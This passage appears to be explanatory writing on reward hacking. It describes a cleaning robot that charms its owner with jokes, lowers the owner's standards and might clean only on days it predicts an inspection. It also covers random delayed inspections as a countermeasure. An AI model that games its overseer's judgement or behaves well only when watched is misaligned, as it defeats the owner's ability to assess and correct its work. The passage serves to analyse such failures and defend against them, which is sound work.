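An owner could also inspect the floor the next day, when the effect of the robot's jokes has worn off. The owner does not need to do this after every job, which would be tiring. If the owner inspects one job in ten, a reward of more than 2 points per unit of work on those jobs averages more than 0.2 points per unit across all jobs. The robot must not be able to predict which jobs the owner will inspect, or it could clean only on those days.

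A robot that learns only from immediate reward would ignore a review that arrives tomorrow, unless the software linked the review to the work it concerns. Delayed reviews also slow learning, because the robot may repeat a mistake many times before the first review arrives.

The sketching and robot photographer studies both collected explicit reviews alongside facial reactions, but neither used them to stop an agent from seeking reactions.

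If the robot has already lowered its owner's standards, the owner will be too generous when reviewing its work later. A stranger would not have this problem, but may not know how clean the owner originally wanted the floor.
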